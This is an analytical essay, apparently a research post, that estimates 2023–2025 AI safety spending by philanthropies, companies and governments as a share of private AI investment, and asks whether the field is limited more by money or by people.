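Companies' safety work is also hard to separate from their other work. McAleese credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The technique helps developers control a model's behavior, but it also makes chatbots more useful and easier to sell, so OpenAI might have paid for it even without any concern about catastrophic risk.

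### Company-funded grants in 2023

AI companies also announced two grant programs in late 2023, each worth about $10 million. Neither was paid for entirely by companies.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as supporters, along with Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The companies and philanthropists together committed over $10 million. The fund made its first grants in April 2024, so the money counts toward commitments for 2023 but not toward what researchers received that year.

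The Frontier Model Forum's member companies had also made public commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find weaknesses in their systems. The forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes the fund as an important part of meeting those commitments.

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes the second program, announced in December. OpenAI, "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to university labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization. If so, at least $5 million belongs in the philanthropic total for 2023, which would raise the main ratio from 0.077% to 0.082%.

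OpenAI has since announced a larger grant in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, giving $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Any total of company and government spending would have to count that money only once.

### Government and university spending

The largest single sum in 2023 came from the British government. In April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced about $125 million (at $1.25 to the pound) for a Foundation Model Taskforce. This was more than the philanthropy counted worldwide that year, but much of it was not for safety. According to the announcement, the taskforce would spend the money on AI infrastructure and on AI for public services, partly to help British companies.

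The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), explains that the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, while the department kept the work on public services and on developing the country's AI industry. The department promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided the need continued.

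The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has a budget of £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, according to DSIT (2025). If its 2024–25 budget was also about £66 million, and the original £100 million covered the two years from April 2023, that leaves about £34 million ($42 million) for the first year. This is a better low estimate for 2023 than the full £100 million, although some of it would still have been for other work.

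The institute's budget also provides a check on McAleese's assumed costs per person. He counted about 75 people there in 2025. At $1.30 to the pound, its £66 million budget is about $86 million, or $1.1 million per person, nearly twice what he assumed for OpenAI. He may have missed some of the staff, as he seems to have done at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a member told him that it had about 18 technical staff, not 10. But the institute also pays for things other than staff, such as outside research.

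Britain spent another £27.7 million (about $35 million) on the AI Safety Summit, a two-day international meeting in November 2023, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. This equals 43% of the philanthropic funding counted for that year. The calculation below excludes the summit's cost because much of the money probably went to hosting a large diplomatic event, though the summit may have influenced policy.

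The US National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $10 million a year in 2023 and 2024 for research on making systems that learn from data reliable in unfamiliar conditions. It excluded projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better performance. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the $20 million total and treated the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

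Many of the projects were about more ordinary dangers. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, including ones on self-driving cars, home robots and power grids. But Harvard researchers received money to study the near-term and long-term safety of generative AI, which is closer to what safety donors usually fund. Counting the whole program therefore overstates public funding for that kind of work. If Open Philanthropy's contribution is spread evenly over the two years, the public share was $7.5 million a year.

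McAleese put other academic spending at only about $1 million a year, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million, because he thought Open Philanthropy and similar donors already funded most of the university groups working on AI safety. He also cited an estimate that academia contributes about as much as donors in effective altruism do. That estimate includes research on related topics, such as making AI systems easier to understand, but at a lower weight. Research on why image classifiers fail, for example, may help AI safety even if the professor doing it doesn't use the term.

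### The ratio with other spending included

The table adds each kind of spending in turn to the 2023 grants and divides the running total by that year's $104.34 billion in private investment. The ratios are calculated from the sources above.

| Spending | Amount | Running total | Share of private investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $80.3 million | $80.3 million | 0.077% |
| Company safety teams | $32 million | $112.3 million | 0.108% |
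| Company-funded grant programs | $20 million | $132.3 million | 0.127% |
| NSF, without Open Philanthropy's share | $7.5 million | $139.8 million | 0.134% |
| Other academic research | $1 million | $140.8 million | 0.135% |
| UK taskforce, whole £100 million | $125 million | $265.8 million | 0.255% |

The ratio more than triples, but the UK taskforce accounts for two-thirds of the increase. Counting only £34 million for the taskforce gives a total of about $183 million and a ratio of 0.176%. Using the low or high end of McAleese's range for company teams would change either ratio by at most about 0.02 percentage points.

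This wider ratio may not have risen by 2025, even though the philanthropic ratio did. Grants that year were $430 million to $495 million, and the UK institute's budget was about $86 million. Company teams would add $48 million by McAleese's 2025 count, or up to $225 million by Olson's. The total is between $564 million and $806 million, or 0.16% to 0.23% of private investment. That percentage range overlaps the one for 2023. The total leaves out spending by other governments, so it may be too low.

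British public funding is the main reason for the difference. It equaled 0.04% to 0.12% of global private investment in 2023, depending on how much of the taskforce's money one counts, but about 0.025% in 2025. The claim that safety spending has fallen far behind investment is correct for the British government.

### Whether a low ratio shows underfunding

Funders usually argue for more money by pointing to the dangers. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that AI safety was underfunded relative to the scale of the risks, and compared its funding with climate philanthropy. It cited a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated that AI systems able to match top virologists on certain laboratory problems would make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely in any given year by 2028. Within months of the survey, AI systems had reached some of those abilities.

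The ratio, near a tenth of a percent, seems to strengthen this argument. Investors pay for more capable AI because they can profit from it, but the benefits of preventing a disaster go mostly to people who never pay for the work, so one would expect too little spending on safety. Coefficient Giving makes a similar point about Epoch AI's public data on AI progress, which companies often have little commercial reason to produce.

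Investment and grants buy different things. Investors receive shares in a company, which may keep their money in the bank or spend it on data centers, while grants mostly pay people. If AI chips cost $30,000 each, $10 million buys about 330 of them, or a year's work by 25 researchers at McAleese's figure of $400,000 each, but the equal cost doesn't show that the chips and the researchers are equally important.

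The imbalance looks much smaller when measured in people instead of dollars. McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, including those at companies and in government. That is one for every ten employees of the four companies in Olson's column, whereas donors gave about $1 for every $700 to $800 of private investment. The staffing ratio understates the imbalance because thousands of other companies also develop AI.

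One reason the ratio may matter is that safety researchers increasingly need the same expensive resources as AI companies. They need chips to run experiments on large models, and the companies developing those models want to hire them. Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. If more investment raises the price of researchers and computing, the same grant buys less safety work. The ratio would then be useful, though measuring those prices directly would be better.

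Another objection is that much of the investment goes to companies that apply AI to particular tasks, such as accounting, and never build an advanced system. Narrower measures of investment address part of this objection, and grants still equal only a few tenths of a percent of those totals. Applications should not be excluded entirely, because a company that raises money to build a coding assistant may spend much of it on access to another company's model, which helps fund the next model.

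A more serious problem is that the ratio's denominator, private investment, includes money that companies spend on safety. When Anthropic raises $13 billion, all of it counts as investment, including whatever it spends on safety researchers. For example, if investors put in $100 billion, companies spend $1 billion of that on safety, and donors give $80 million, the funding ratio is 0.08%, but total safety spending is 1.08% of investment. On the available estimates, the correction is small, because Olson's 373 people would cost less than 0.07% of private investment in 2025. It could be much larger if safety teams use a substantial share of the companies' computing power.

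Company spending also can't fully replace independent work. DSIT wrote in 2023 that most testing of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and that outsiders could not verify the results. A company can decide what its safety team studies and whether to publish the findings. Donors who want someone to challenge the company therefore have good reason to fund that work separately, however large the company's own team is. This reasoning supports independent funding but does not justify any particular ratio.

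Nobody has shown what ratio would be enough. Finke calls the right share for safety one of the most important questions of our time and thinks it should be very high, but he doesn't try to calculate it. The answer depends on whether the amount of safety work needed grows with investment. If making advanced AI safe took $400 million of research a year, however many companies built it, grants of $80 million in 2023 would be far too little and grants of $430 million in 2025 would be enough. If investment then doubled and grants stayed the same, the ratio would halve, but the grants would still be enough.

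If every new system needs its own tests and safeguards, the same fall would matter a lot. Both assumptions are probably partly true. A good method for detecting deception might work on many systems, but someone would still have to apply it to each one. Until researchers can estimate how much safety work carries over between systems and how much must be repeated for each one, a low ratio is a reason to look for neglected projects, but not proof that they exist.

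### Whether money is the limit

A more direct test of underfunding is whether good projects are going without money. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in 2024 that they were. He had just helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which allocated over $19 million in a round that had aimed for $5 million to $15 million, but still could not fill all the funding gaps. The fund also published a list of organizations that would have received more if the round had been $5 million or $10 million larger.

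One of Todd's examples was SecureBio, which works on biological risks, including those from AI. It received $250,000, but he would have been happy to see it get $1 million. Another was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It had enough money in the short term, but its computing budget was growing rapidly. Todd warned that the fund had put less effort into its list than into its grants. As one of the people recommending grants, he was also likely to believe in the projects he had assessed.

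Much of the problem Todd described came from depending on one donor. He estimated that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main source of money, provided more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. Good Ventures had stopped supporting several kinds of work, and he guessed that groups doing that work could reach only about 25% of the available money and had to be 1.5 to 3 times as promising as other applicants to get funded. A larger total would not help these groups if it came from a donor who would not support them.

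Two years later, in September 2026, Coefficient Giving described the opposite shortage. It said that staff time was "the main thing" preventing it from doing more, and that the field had more promising projects than people to work on them. A typical grant already needed the agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving still expected to reject many good proposals because it wanted to concentrate on its most important ones.

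These accounts can be reconciled. Todd had also noted that Open Philanthropy was short of staff and could easily miss new organizations that needed less than $250,000. Investigating a $50 million grant probably doesn't take 200 times as long as investigating a $250,000 one, so a busy funder with plenty of money has a reason to prefer large grants. Small organizations can then go without money because the funder lacks the staff to assess them.

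Money can also relieve a shortage of researchers, but slowly, because donors can fund more training places right away but can't quickly produce researchers able to supervise the trainees. McAleese points out that the SERI MATS training program had 460 applicants in the summer of 2023 and accepted about 60, for less than $1 million in total. He thought plenty of capable people wanted to enter the field, and that experienced mentors were probably scarcer than money.

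Funding for AI safety seems to have grown faster than the number of people working on it, which fits the view that the field is now limited more by people than by money. McAleese counted 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, a 2.75-fold increase, while yearly grants roughly quadrupled from an estimated $117 million. Both comparisons are rough, since the later grant totals cover more funders and include money for future years. If funding did grow faster, some of the extra money has gone to higher pay and computing, or grantees have not spent it yet.
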